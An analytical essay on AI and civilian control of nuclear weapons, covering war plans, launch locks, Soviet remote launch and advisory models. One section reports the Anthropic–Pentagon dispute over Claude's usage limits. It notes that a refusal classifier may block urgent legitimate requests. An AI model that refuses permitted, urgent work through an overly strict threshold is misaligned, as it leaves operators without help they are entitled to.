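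A better classifier would ease the trade-off. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster by combining data from several sensors. If this works, engineers could have fewer false positives without missing more attacks, but they would still have to choose a threshold.

### Broad guidance and detailed war plans

American planners had this kind of influence long before anyone proposed learned models. During the Cold War, they produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which matched weapons to targets and grouped them into options for the president. *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe 2006) describes how civilians controlled it. Walter Slocombe knew the process from the civilian side because he was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 1994 to 2001.

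The secretary of defense's staff consulted Strategic Command in turning the president's directive into detailed guidance, the Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy. Strategic Command's planners then had to follow that guidance. The secretary had to approve the resulting plan each year before it took effect, so formal authority stayed with civilians.

Their review was limited. Slocombe writes that civilians checked whether the plan followed the guidance, covered the right contingencies, and had predicted effects that were neither too small nor too large. They didn't examine timing or the assignment of weapons. Only a handful of officers, and even fewer civilians, knew all the details, and the plan's complexity left detailed planning "very much a matter left to the military staffs." The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) is harsher, reporting that very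 few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and that even fewer understood the method for turning presidential guidance into warhead numbers and targets.

Figures for the 1971 plan from the National Security Archive make it hard to accept Slocombe's reassuring suggestion that most operational details may be irrelevant to policy. The plan sorted its targets into three categories, code-named Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. A retaliatory strike on all three required about 4,000 weapons against 6,400 installations, while a strike on Alpha and Bravo alone required 3,200 weapons against 2,100 installations. A president who left out the Charlie targets would therefore have spared two-thirds of the installations but still used four-fifths of the weapons. Part of the reason may be that some installations stood close together, so one weapon could cover several. Still, a president who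 wanted to hold back would probably have cared that this option cut the number of weapons by only a fifth, and he could have learned that only from the planners' calculations.

Defaults also mattered because China stayed on the target list unless someone asked to exempt it, which the Furtherance instructions apparently failed to do. A maximal attack on Chinese military and urban-industrial targets would have used about 600 weapons. If the planners had instead excluded each country unless someone asked to add it, the same targets and weapons would have been available, but a president who made no such request would have attacked fewer countries.

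Civilians did push back. According to the National Security Archive (2020), defense officials used presidential guidance in a 1974 directive to make commanders develop options ranging from limited to major strikes. Slocombe describes a long contest in which civilians usually wanted more flexibility and the military wanted more certainty and effectiveness. Technicians argued that the process was so complex that only careful advance planning could keep events under control. They may well have been right, but the complexity also made the planners hard to overrule, since few others could tell whether a change was feasible.

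The Nautilus Institute thinks the planners' expertise shaped the guidance. In its account, Strategic Command's analysis and lobbying between 1991 and 1996 restrained the ambitions for disarmament present early in the 1994 review of nuclear policy. Slocombe reports that civilian access and influence grew during the Cold War. The two accounts are compatible, since civilians could have gained more say over the principles of the plan while still depending on the military for the analysis. Both sources also had a stake, because Slocombe had helped to run the system and the Nautilus Institute wanted to change it.

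The war plans support a moderate form of the configurer argument. Planners had a great deal of real authority because the guidance was broad, the details were secret and few civilians had time to learn them. Still, a civilian with a security clearance and enough time could read the plan and count the weapons, but could not open a learned model and find the rule it uses to tell a missile from a satellite launch.

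### AI companies as configurers

Private firms and laboratories have always had some influence over nuclear weapons. Slocombe describes the American weapons laboratories as a powerful technical community outside the military chain of command that political leaders must oversee separately. Companies that build large AI models may become another such community. Saltini and colleagues report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, arranged for cleared researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories to test its models, and that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, worked with the government to evaluate what its model could do in the nuclear domain. They take this work and Strategic Command's plans as a sign that advanced AI is very likely already entering nuclear command. The laboratory work is weak evidence of this, because laboratories can do research and safety testing without putting any model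 near a warning center.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates what it means for a company to configure a military system. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*, the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology to employ nuclear or conventional weapons without human involvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced its limits through both its contracts and safeguards in its models.

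The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), citing people familiar with the administration, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to let Claude help stop incoming hypersonic missiles. Amodei supposedly replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defense. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defense official tells much the same story, but about an intercontinental missile and a meeting in January instead of early December.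 No public record settles what Amodei said.

The two sides were close on nuclear use, which does not include shooting down a missile. A senior defense official told the Washington Post, in a report the Inquirer carried, that it was still policy to keep a human in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides disagreed about who should guarantee such limits. Anthropic wanted them in its contract, while Michael reportedly held that the government, not technology firms, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. In Feaver's terms, Michael was defending assertive control against a contractor, although a contract limit that barred a machine from firing would also have kept the decision with people.

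In March the Pentagon told its commanders to remove Anthropic's AI from key systems. CBS News reported that these included systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. This suggests that Claude had some role in nuclear work, but a system "for nuclear weapons" might only schedule maintenance, so it doesn't follow that Claude was helping to judge missile warnings.

The courts then considered how much control a company has over a model it has delivered. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. Michael had cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights." Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company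 shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them legally irrelevant.

This is close to the configurer argument, since the majority saw a risk in the developer's ordinary work of training and did not require a bad motive. But the case was about procurement law, and the majority gave the secretary of defense wide latitude to judge the risk. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had been concerned with sabotage and deception, not with a contractor openly enforcing limits the government disliked. A federal court in California had meanwhile struck down a separate designation under a narrower law, calling the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In October, Anthropic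 asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Replacing Anthropic with a competitor would still leave a company shaping the model, because competitors train their models too. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI writes that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring software around the model, and that it will run and update classifiers to check for forbidden uses. A classifier that blocks requests has a threshold, and it may refuse an urgent, legitimate request if the threshold is too strict or let a forbidden one through if it is too loose. The published contract also bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that require human approval under law, regulation or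 Pentagon policy. That would cover a nuclear launch for as long as the policy requires a person to approve one.

The Pentagon has also tried to influence this configuration. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining a contract document that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Nothing links the request to nuclear weapons. But officers who can refuse an order are one of the main safeguards in nuclear command, and such a requirement would be a way to set in advance how often a machine refuses.

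Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and he called relying on a single model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Having several suppliers reduces each one's influence but gives the official who chooses among them more to decide. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended nuclear threats much more often than others. An official who replaced one model with a faster one could therefore change how readily the system recommended a nuclear threat, without having thought about nuclear weapons at all.

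### Approval, staff work and unintended behavior

Defenders of civilian control can reply that leaders are free to approve and audit the settings. If a president reads about A and B, asks questions and picks B, then B is her decision, and the engineer who enters it is carrying out an order. This reply is right, within limits, and automation doesn't have to move power to the configurers. Slocombe recounts a precedent from 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, did not want to give Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, a report on targets before the army chief of staff had approved it. When Groves called it a military matter, Stimson answered, "This is a question I am settling myself."

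Stimson knew there was a question to settle, but a secretary who receives a finished system for approval, with B already chosen and no mention of A, may sign without realizing that anyone made a choice. The yearly approval of the war plan shows that a person can sign something while knowing very little about its details. Contractors can make an audit even harder. Lawfare describes the government's concern that Anthropic's products might contain undisclosed guardrails, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, which depends on its intellectual property rights. Without sufficient rights and access, a civilian reviewer has to take the supplier's word for what the system does.

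Another objection is that configuring automation is ordinary staff work. Every leader depends on people who decide which reports reach her and in what order. If each of them is a delegate, then every nuclear state has always been delegative, and Feaver's distinction no longer separates one state from another. Choosing a cable or a file format is staff work, because leaders with different views on nuclear risk would all want the one that works best. The argument should apply only to choices like the one between A and B, which those leaders would disagree about even if they accepted every number in the table.

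Settings also differ from memos in timing. If an aide leaves something out of a briefing, the president can ask about it while the aide is still in the room, but she can't do that with a threshold chosen five years ago by someone who may have left the government. Settings also outlast the leaders who approved them. Slocombe notes that a president's nuclear directive stays in force until a successor changes it, and that some presidents have kept their predecessor's order throughout their term.

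The hardest objection concerns learned models. If nobody intended what a model does, it seems wrong to say that power has passed to the people who trained it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, during the argument in Anthropic's case, Judge Gregory Katsas put aside the worry about a kill switch and said that a concern would remain: "The model is unpredictable." A developer who can't predict the model can't use it to get her way, so the leader loses some control without anyone else gaining it.

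This seems correct for individual cases. No engineer chose the score of 0.96 for a particular satellite launch. But engineers can choose how often the classifier misses attacks and how often it raises false alarms, at least on test data, without being able to explain any single score. So the power to set the balance between always and never can pass to the configurers even if nobody controls what happens in a given case. Configurers have less of this power over a language-model agent, because there may be no single setting that controls how readily it escalates. Payne's researchers could measure how GPT-5.2 behaved under a deadline, but nobody had set that behavior.

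Even the power over error rates depends on how well anyone can measure them. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier wrongly flags no more than one false alert in a million, engineers would have to run it on about three million false alerts without a single wrong flag. They could perhaps collect that many, but they have no real attacks on which to test the claim that it catches 95 percent of them, so that figure would depend on the simulations. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that methods for testing and validating AI were still at a very early stage and had to improve before military use would be safe, especially in systems that authorize force.

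### What would make the settings the leader's own

In a useful review, the leader's staff would start by showing her at least two settings and telling her how many attacks each would miss, how many false alarms each would raise, and what happens after a flag. They would also tell her which figures come from real data and which from simulation, and what they assumed about how often an alert is real. She or the secretary of defense would then choose a setting and record the reasons. The review need not take long, and it would cover only the few settings that trade one nuclear risk for another.

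She would also need people who could tell her that the numbers were wrong. Slocombe argues that formal authority is meaningful only if leaders have access to information and enough staff to use it. For a learned model, leaders would need civilian experts who don't work for the supplier or for the command that uses the system, and who can run their own tests on the version in service. The Pentagon would have to secure that access by contract before buying the model, since it would have less leverage afterward.

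Congress could require a formal assessment of any learned model in the warning chain, similar to the one it created by law for the nuclear stockpile, and could require the model's developers to be among those who sign it. In Slocombe's account, the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command take part each year in assessing whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and the secretaries of defense and energy then send the assessment to the president and Congress.

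A yearly review would be too slow on its own. As Katsas remarked, the AI of three months from now may be totally different from today's. The approval would therefore have to lapse whenever someone retrained the model, replaced it, changed a threshold or connected its output to a new system. A new president would also have to approve the settings again. These rules would delay improvements, and an old version might miss a new type of missile while reviewers tested its replacement. A leader might accept that delay in nuclear warning even if she would not in logistics.

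For a language-model agent with broad instructions, the staff might be unable to give error rates reliable enough for the leader to sign off on. She could still approve the agent, but she would be delegating decisions to it, much as Eisenhower did to his commanders, and could not claim its later choices as her own. With the classifier, a leader who knew that setting B would miss one attack in twenty might still choose it and pay for a second kind of sensor to catch the attacks it missed.

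## The argument that automation strengthens central civilian control

A leader may control her weapons better through a machine than through officers if she has chosen the settings herself and has people who can check them. On this view, the machine is a way for her to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons to herself.

The argument starts from the premise that leaders delegate because they can't do the work themselves. A president cannot guard thousands of warheads, carry an order to a silo in Montana or turn the launch key. She depends on subordinates, any of whom might act without her order or fail to carry it out. If a machine keeps a bomb from detonating until someone enters a code that only she can release, her control no longer depends on the loyalty of the officer who holds the bomb. If a machine relays her order directly to the missile, no headquarters along the way can block it,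 and if a machine also fires the missile, no crew has to agree. Fewer people have a say, so control becomes more assertive in Feaver's sense.

Both superpowers built such machines decades ago. The United States put coded locks on its weapons, and the Soviet Union built equipment for firing missiles remotely from Moscow.

### The sentry and the lock

Around 1960, American inspectors visiting NATO airfields found aircraft ready to take off with live American nuclear bombs and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At a German base, the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist among the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

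A permissive action link (PAL) was a better safeguard than the sentry because the pilot could not use a locked bomb even when it was under his wing.

In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, sent him a memo on the subject, which is part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

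- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it

He thought existing safeguards already met the first aim, at least in part. The last aim would need further work on weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

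Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get a simple electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner estimated the costs of five programs, and Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered American as well as allied forces in NATO and would cost about $23 million.

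Wiesner also wrote that the numbers could be held "at any echelon of command." If the American officer guarding the weapon had the number, the weapon would be just as ready as before. This fits Arceneaux's point that locks make control assertive only if leaders keep the codes from the people who hold the weapons.

The armed forces disliked the idea. The Joint Chiefs doubted that any one device could make weapons both safer and readier, and they cared more about readiness. The developers changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, which sounded less restrictive. Wiesner answered that anyone able to send an order to fire could send the unlocking code with it. That is true, but it doesn't help a commander who has advance permission to fire if no order can reach him.

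### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order covered weapons in the European theater. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off the decision for the Minuteman missiles in American silos until a feasibility study was ready. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later recalled personally making sure that the missiles got their locks.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes telling McNamara that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination, which SAC had set to eight zeros. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged." Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, recalled a checklist that required crews to make sure no one had accidentally dialed in any digit other than zero. In his account, SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock getting in the way of an authorized one.

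The Air Force denies the story. It told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM," according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a technical manual in force in June 1973, the code switches in the launch center were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist had a step for turning a separate switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. According to SAC's official history for 1977, a project called Rivet Save removed the enable code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability." From then on, crews had to dial in a code that arrived with the launch order, and the March 1978 manual includes a new step for doing so.

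These papers don't quite prove that the zeros were the code. The zeros might have been a neutral setting, with the working code stored elsewhere in the equipment, in which case the Air Force's denial could be literally true. This would make no difference to civilian control. SAC's history confirms that before 1977 the crew had everything it needed in the room, so the lock did not make the crew wait for anyone.

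SAC fixed the lock mainly to save money rather than to strengthen presidential control. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would be on duty more often, and it proposed to let one of the two officers nap during a shift. That meant relaxing the rule that two people always watch each other, so SAC needed another safeguard while one officer slept. The argument for automation is accurate about this change, since a device took over a guard's job and crews lost the ability to fire without orders from above. But for years before the fix, McNamara had believed the lock was working when it wasn't, and he might have kept a closer watch on the crews without it.

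### How long a lock holds

Narang points out that even a well-run PAL only delays a determined custodian, and the length of the delay depends on the design. Some early PALs took a four-digit number, which allows 10,000 possibilities. At 30 seconds per try, a thief could test them all in about 83 hours and would on average need half that time. If the lock shut down after five wrong guesses, his chance of success would fall to one in 2,000. He might then try to wire around the lock, so designers made later PALs disable the weapon when someone tampers with them. The delay helps if loyal troops can get the weapon back in time, but it helps much less if the whole garrison has changed sides.

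Leaders can also open the lock themselves, and in a war they may do it early. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, argue that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president's first order and are weak after it. A president who chose a limited strike would normally release a selective code that frees only certain missiles. But she would have reasons to release more, since a missile might fail, a new target might appear, or she might lose contact while a helicopter took her to safety. A "universal unlock code" would let crews launch everything they had. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's command center could then order further strikes without her, and a submarine crew that had lost touch with both could launch on its own.

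Closing the lock again is slow because the National Security Agency has to issue new codes and someone has to carry them to every missile base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines may need days or weeks to return to port.

No president has been in this position, so Blair and his co-authors reason from the incentives one would face. A cautious president might refuse to release the universal code. But if she did release it, American control would go from assertive to delegative within minutes, just when she was trying to keep the war small. Blair and his co-authors conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes. A lock that closed by itself after a few hours would be a more direct remedy, but if the enemy had cut communications by then, crews with a valid order might be unable to fire their missiles.

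### Firing from Moscow

At first, the Soviet Union maintained central control without electronics. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that for about a decade the weapons industry stored and assembled the bombs and would have released them to the armed forces only when necessary. This stopped working in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began keeping missiles in silos with their warheads attached. Launch crews then had custody of armed weapons, as American crews did.

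The command system that followed had to deliver a launch order even under nuclear attack and also keep crews from firing without one. Its designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig, drawing on Yarynich's book, describes what is in effect a lock on the entire force. In peacetime the missiles are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The national leadership must first send a "preliminary command," which opens the channels that carry launch orders. The leaders can then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on their own territory, before deciding whether to fire.

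Like the American unlock codes, the preliminary command might be sent early. Podvig notes that the bar for sending it was not prohibitively high, because it was not itself an order to launch. But it also gave a reserve command post the conditional launch authority associated with Perimeter.

Remote launch centralized control much more than a lock did. The General Staff could fire land-based missiles from command centers near Moscow, or from alternates in places such as Penza, bypassing subordinate headquarters and launch crews, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), Blair said the Soviets of the early 1980s "went fairly overboard with their infatuation with automation." The newspaper said the system covered many of the newest strategic weapons,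 so older missiles presumably still needed their crews.

This is close to the full central control that automation is supposed to provide. Crews could not launch without Moscow, and they could not stop Moscow from launching. Perimeter's command rockets extended this control to situations where the ordinary communication links were gone.

### Central control without civilians

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over the government. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space research program, told the Los Angeles Times that a launch required two sets of codes, which the chief of the General Staff would combine. Gorbachev had one set and his defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, had the other. Yazov was one of the plotters, and Sagdeyev thought they had probably taken Gorbachev's codes as well. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American arms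 control specialist, said that people usually worry about terrorists or "a mad battery commander," but here the danger was at the top. A system that carries out orders from the center without intermediaries protects well against a rogue battery commander, but it makes anyone who seizes the center more dangerous.

The newspaper first reported that General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, had backed the coup, then printed a correction saying that nobody had established this and that Gorbachev denied it. According to The Moscow Times, Moiseyev later told an Italian newspaper that he had been in complete control of the arsenal and had blocked the politicians out of the system. He had good reason to sound reassuring, so his word is weak evidence of what the equipment allowed. If he was right, he had kept the weapons from both the plotters and the lawful president, and control was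 fully centralized but entirely military.

It is unclear how much the Soviet design relied on civilians even in normal times. Podvig writes that the national leadership had to authorize the preliminary command, probably in a call that included the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. He is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. But Blair claimed in 1993 that the Russian military held all the codes for an all-out attack, which suggests that the generals followed the authorization rule but could physically have launched without it. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the early-warning center sends its alarm to the General Staff's command post, so the General Staff would also have been among the first to hear of an attack.

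American locks have a milder form of the same weakness. Blair (2018) notes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the codes in a launch order are "held exclusively by the Pentagon war room and alternate command centers." Crews assume that an order with matching codes came from the president. Since 1977 the locks have stopped missile crews from acting without the command centers, but procedure and the habit of obedience, not the locks, keep the command centers from acting without the president.

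A defender of automation can reply that who holds the codes is a choice leaders make, not a flaw in the equipment. Leaders could give the codes to civilians, as India reportedly did when it required two codes from civilian authorities to arm a warhead. Generals who wanted to use a weapon would then need the civilians' cooperation, which a regulation alone could not guarantee. This seems right, and it means that automation can strengthen civilian control where civilians already hold the codes, but strengthens the general staff where the general staff holds them.

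### Crews who might refuse

Removing the crew, which proponents of this argument count as a gain, also removes people who might refuse an unlawful or mistaken order. Their refusal is one of the few things that could stop a leader who had lost her judgment.

How much protection launch crews offer is open to doubt. Suppose each of the five crews in an American missile squadron had a 50 percent chance of refusing a suspicious order, and each decided independently. Two votes are enough to launch, so at least four crews would have to refuse to prevent it. The probability of that is 6 in 32, or about 19 percent. If each crew had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the probability would rise to about 74 percent, but still for only that one squadron. The crews would also all be reading the same message, so they would probably all obey it or all doubt it, and they would know very little about why it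 had been sent.

Blair is skeptical for other reasons. The military trains its people to obey civilians, and two commanders of STRATCOM who said publicly that they would refuse an illegal order did not explain what would make one illegal. The launch order goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, so a senior commander who objected at that stage could try to cancel it but would almost certainly be too late. Blair adds that if officers refused often enough to matter, they might undermine civilian control.

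That last point is a strong reply for automation, but it doesn't cover every case. An officer's refusal takes a rightful decision away from the president only if the order is lawful. When a false alarm could lead to a lawful order, the useful objectors would be the people who have seen the evidence and can speak to the president before she decides.

Civilians have also relied on people in the chain of command to slow a president down. During the Watergate scandal, the secretaries of defense and state reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from President Nixon. Blair thinks the instruction may have been prudent, though legally dubious. It could work only because Nixon needed officers to launch the missiles and could not fire them himself.

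### The order and the judgment behind it

A leader with perfect control over how orders are carried out may still have little control over the judgment that leads to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, which technically satisfies a promise to keep a human in the loop, but all her information comes from the system. If she could also fire every missile herself, her order would be carried out faithfully even if the system had misled her.

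Automated execution might still improve a president's judgment by giving her more time. In Blair's account, a president facing an incoming attack might have six minutes or less to decide, and the silo-based missiles could all be launched within five minutes of the order. If machines cut those five minutes to almost nothing, she could have nearly twice as long to think. That would be a benefit if she used the time to wait for radar confirmation. But it would require removing the crews, and a country whose missiles could survive an attack could give its leader far more time while keeping its crews.

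### AI at the gate

In a 2025 article, Stanford researcher Lin proposes a more modest way for AI to strengthen human control, by helping decide who gets near nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program already screens people for nuclear duties and is supposed to evaluate them continuously on matters such as debts, drug use, crimes and emotional disorders. This produces a great deal of information, and Lin suggests that AI could flag items of concern for a person to review. He also suggests that AI could help confirm people's identity at the point of entry from patterns in their behavior, such as the way they walk.

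He lists six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky. Predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail, does well because mistakes are usually minor. So does choosing targets before a war, when planners have time to check the results. Choosing them during one is riskier, and so is recommending a course of action, since there may be no clear right answer to check the recommendation against. Lin does not score his own access-control proposals, but they come out roughly like this:

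| Condition | Screening staff | Confirming identity at a door |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | No, if it misses a dangerous person | No, if it admits an impostor |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | Usually | Less in an emergency |
| There are clear facts to check it against | Rarely | Yes |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, if human reviewers stay | Yes, if guards and badges stay |
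| Something else can limit the damage | Partly, through the two-person rule | Partly, through locks on the weapon |

Confirming identity seems the safer use, because engineers can test whether the system identifies officers correctly. Screening is harder to test. Almost nobody tries to misuse a nuclear weapon, so a model would have to learn from past disqualifications, which record whom the program removed, not who would have been dangerous. If supervisors tended to remove people who argued with them, the model might learn to flag argumentative officers. The program would then screen out some of the people most likely to question a bad order, even if a human reviewed every flag.

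Lin's proposals support the idea that automation can tighten control over access. They offer less protection against misuse by a president, because the program screens the people who handle the weapons and their command systems, while only voters screen a president.

### Machines that withhold and machines that act

The argument is much stronger for a PAL than for remote launch. With a PAL, anyone who wants to use the weapon needs the code as well as a willing crew, whereas remote launch removes the need for a crew. Someone who seizes the launch console therefore gains control of the missiles, while someone who steals a PAL code still has to get hold of the weapon. A false command in a remote-launch system could also start a war, but a jammed PAL only prevents the bomb from going off.

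The Soviet system used the preliminary command to keep crews from firing on their own and remote launch to keep them from refusing. Moscow could have adopted the first without the second. A leader who wants both assertive control and the crew's judgment can lock the missiles and still have crews turn the launch keys, which is roughly how the United States has run its Minuteman force since 1977.

Withholding codes also has drawbacks. It can block a rightful launch, and whoever holds the codes can keep them from the head of government, as Moiseyev said he had done. Locks may also encourage other risks, since American commanders came to accept PALs partly because they could then disperse weapons more freely in a crisis. Still, an officer who can only block a launch is much less dangerous than one who can order it alone.

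A learned model could make even a lock less predictable. A PAL compares one number with another, so the people who approve it know when it will open. Suppose engineers added a model that checked whether the voice and manner of the person giving a launch order matched the president's. The model could not fire anything, but a president who had just learned of incoming missiles might not sound like herself, and the model could reject her order for reasons nobody had written down or approved.

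## When AI only warns or advises

Most proposals for AI in nuclear command would have a model sort sensor data, estimate what an adversary intends, or rank the options that officers put before the president. Few would have it lock or fire a weapon. The president would still decide, and would formally delegate nothing. But if she has six minutes and follows the advice every time, the advice largely determines what happens, and her authority to decide may have little practical effect.

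### How advice comes to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled how a superior in a firm can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority passes to a subordinate. She can always overrule him, but she "rubber-stamps" his proposal if he knows much more than she does and their aims don't conflict too badly.

In their model, a superior can choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be so bad for her that she won't pick blindly. She finds out which is best with probability *E*, and her subordinate finds out with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favorite whatever he suggests. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favorite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate's advice therefore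 decides in this share of cases:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the subordinate is a warning system that is informed in 90 percent of cases, so *e* is 0.9. A president with time to question her officers and wait for radar might be independently informed in 60 percent of cases. With less time, that might fall to 20 percent.

| | More time (*E* = 0.6) | Less time (*E* = 0.2) |
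|---|---|---|
| President decides on her own information | 60% | 20% |
| Advice decides | 36% | 72% |
| Neither is informed | 4% | 8% |

The share of cases that the advice decides doubles, although the president has the same legal powers and the same machine.

Aghion and Tirole also model urgency, in a version where the superior starts checking only after a proposal arrives. Their example is a firm with a product that will soon be obsolete. Every day of checking is a day of lost sales, so the shorter the product's life, the less the superior checks. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves the product without checking at all. A president facing incoming missiles has the same reason to check less, because waiting would mean losing weapons.

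The calculation depends heavily on the president having a reason to accept the advice. In the model, the superior also gains something from the subordinate's favorite project, so accepting it is better than doing nothing. Advice to launch nuclear missiles may not meet that condition. If acting on a false alarm would be 100 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, a president with no information of her own should launch only if the advice is more than 99 percent likely to be right. Advice from a system that is right 90 percent of the time should therefore not change her decision.

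The model also assumes that a subordinate who knows nothing admits it. A classifier produces a score for any input, and a language model can produce a fluent answer without any information to support it. If the adviser in the right-hand column always gave an answer, its advice would determine the decision whenever the president was uninformed, which is 80 percent of the time. In a tenth of those cases, the advice would be worthless.

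Two simplifications matter less. The calculation holds *e* fixed, which is wrong for human staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model, they work harder when they expect their superior to interfere less, so their influence would grow even more than the table shows. A fixed *e* is more reasonable for software, which performs the same whether or not anyone follows its advice. The calculation also treats the president's information as independent of the adviser's. If everything on her screen has passed through the same AI model, she isn't independently informed, however long she studies it.

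A leader can lose real authority and still be better off. Suppose that following informed advice is worth, on average, 80 percent as much to the president as the choice she would make if informed herself. Ignoring the cost of gathering information, her expected result is *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × 0.8. If she is informed 20 percent of the time (*E* = 0.2), replacing an adviser who is informed half the time with one who is informed 90 percent of the time raises that result from 0.52 to about 0.78. It also raises the share of cases that the advice decides from 40 to 72 percent.

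A president who adopts a model that warns or advises her, knowing how often she is likely to follow it, has delegated a judgment, as presidents have always done with their warning officers. If nobody has told her that a model is involved, she has lost some control without delegating anything.

### Filtering, estimating and ranking

A leader's chance to overrule the machine depends on whether it sorts data, estimates intentions or ranks options. When it ranks options, she can see the list. The order may sway her and the list may omit something, but she can choose a lower-ranked option or ask why there are no others.

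An estimate of intentions is harder to challenge, because often nothing can confirm or refute it before the president must act. Agahi thinks AI may detect missile launches well but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat. The president may know some of that context, such as that the other side's leader called an hour earlier to offer talks.

Filtering gives the president the least opportunity to object, because she never learns of the signals that the filter discards. Agahi describes several useful ways to filter warnings. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for unusual sensor readings that point to a broken instrument, which would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But if the software wrongly blames a real attack on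 a broken sensor, and operators believe it, no proposal reaches the president. Her power to overrule is then useless, and whoever set the filter's threshold has more influence than she does.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Rubber-stamping a machine's advice can be sensible if the machine is reliable. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It causes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong output. In nuclear warning, the first could mean failing to answer a real attack, and the second could mean answering an attack that never happened. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

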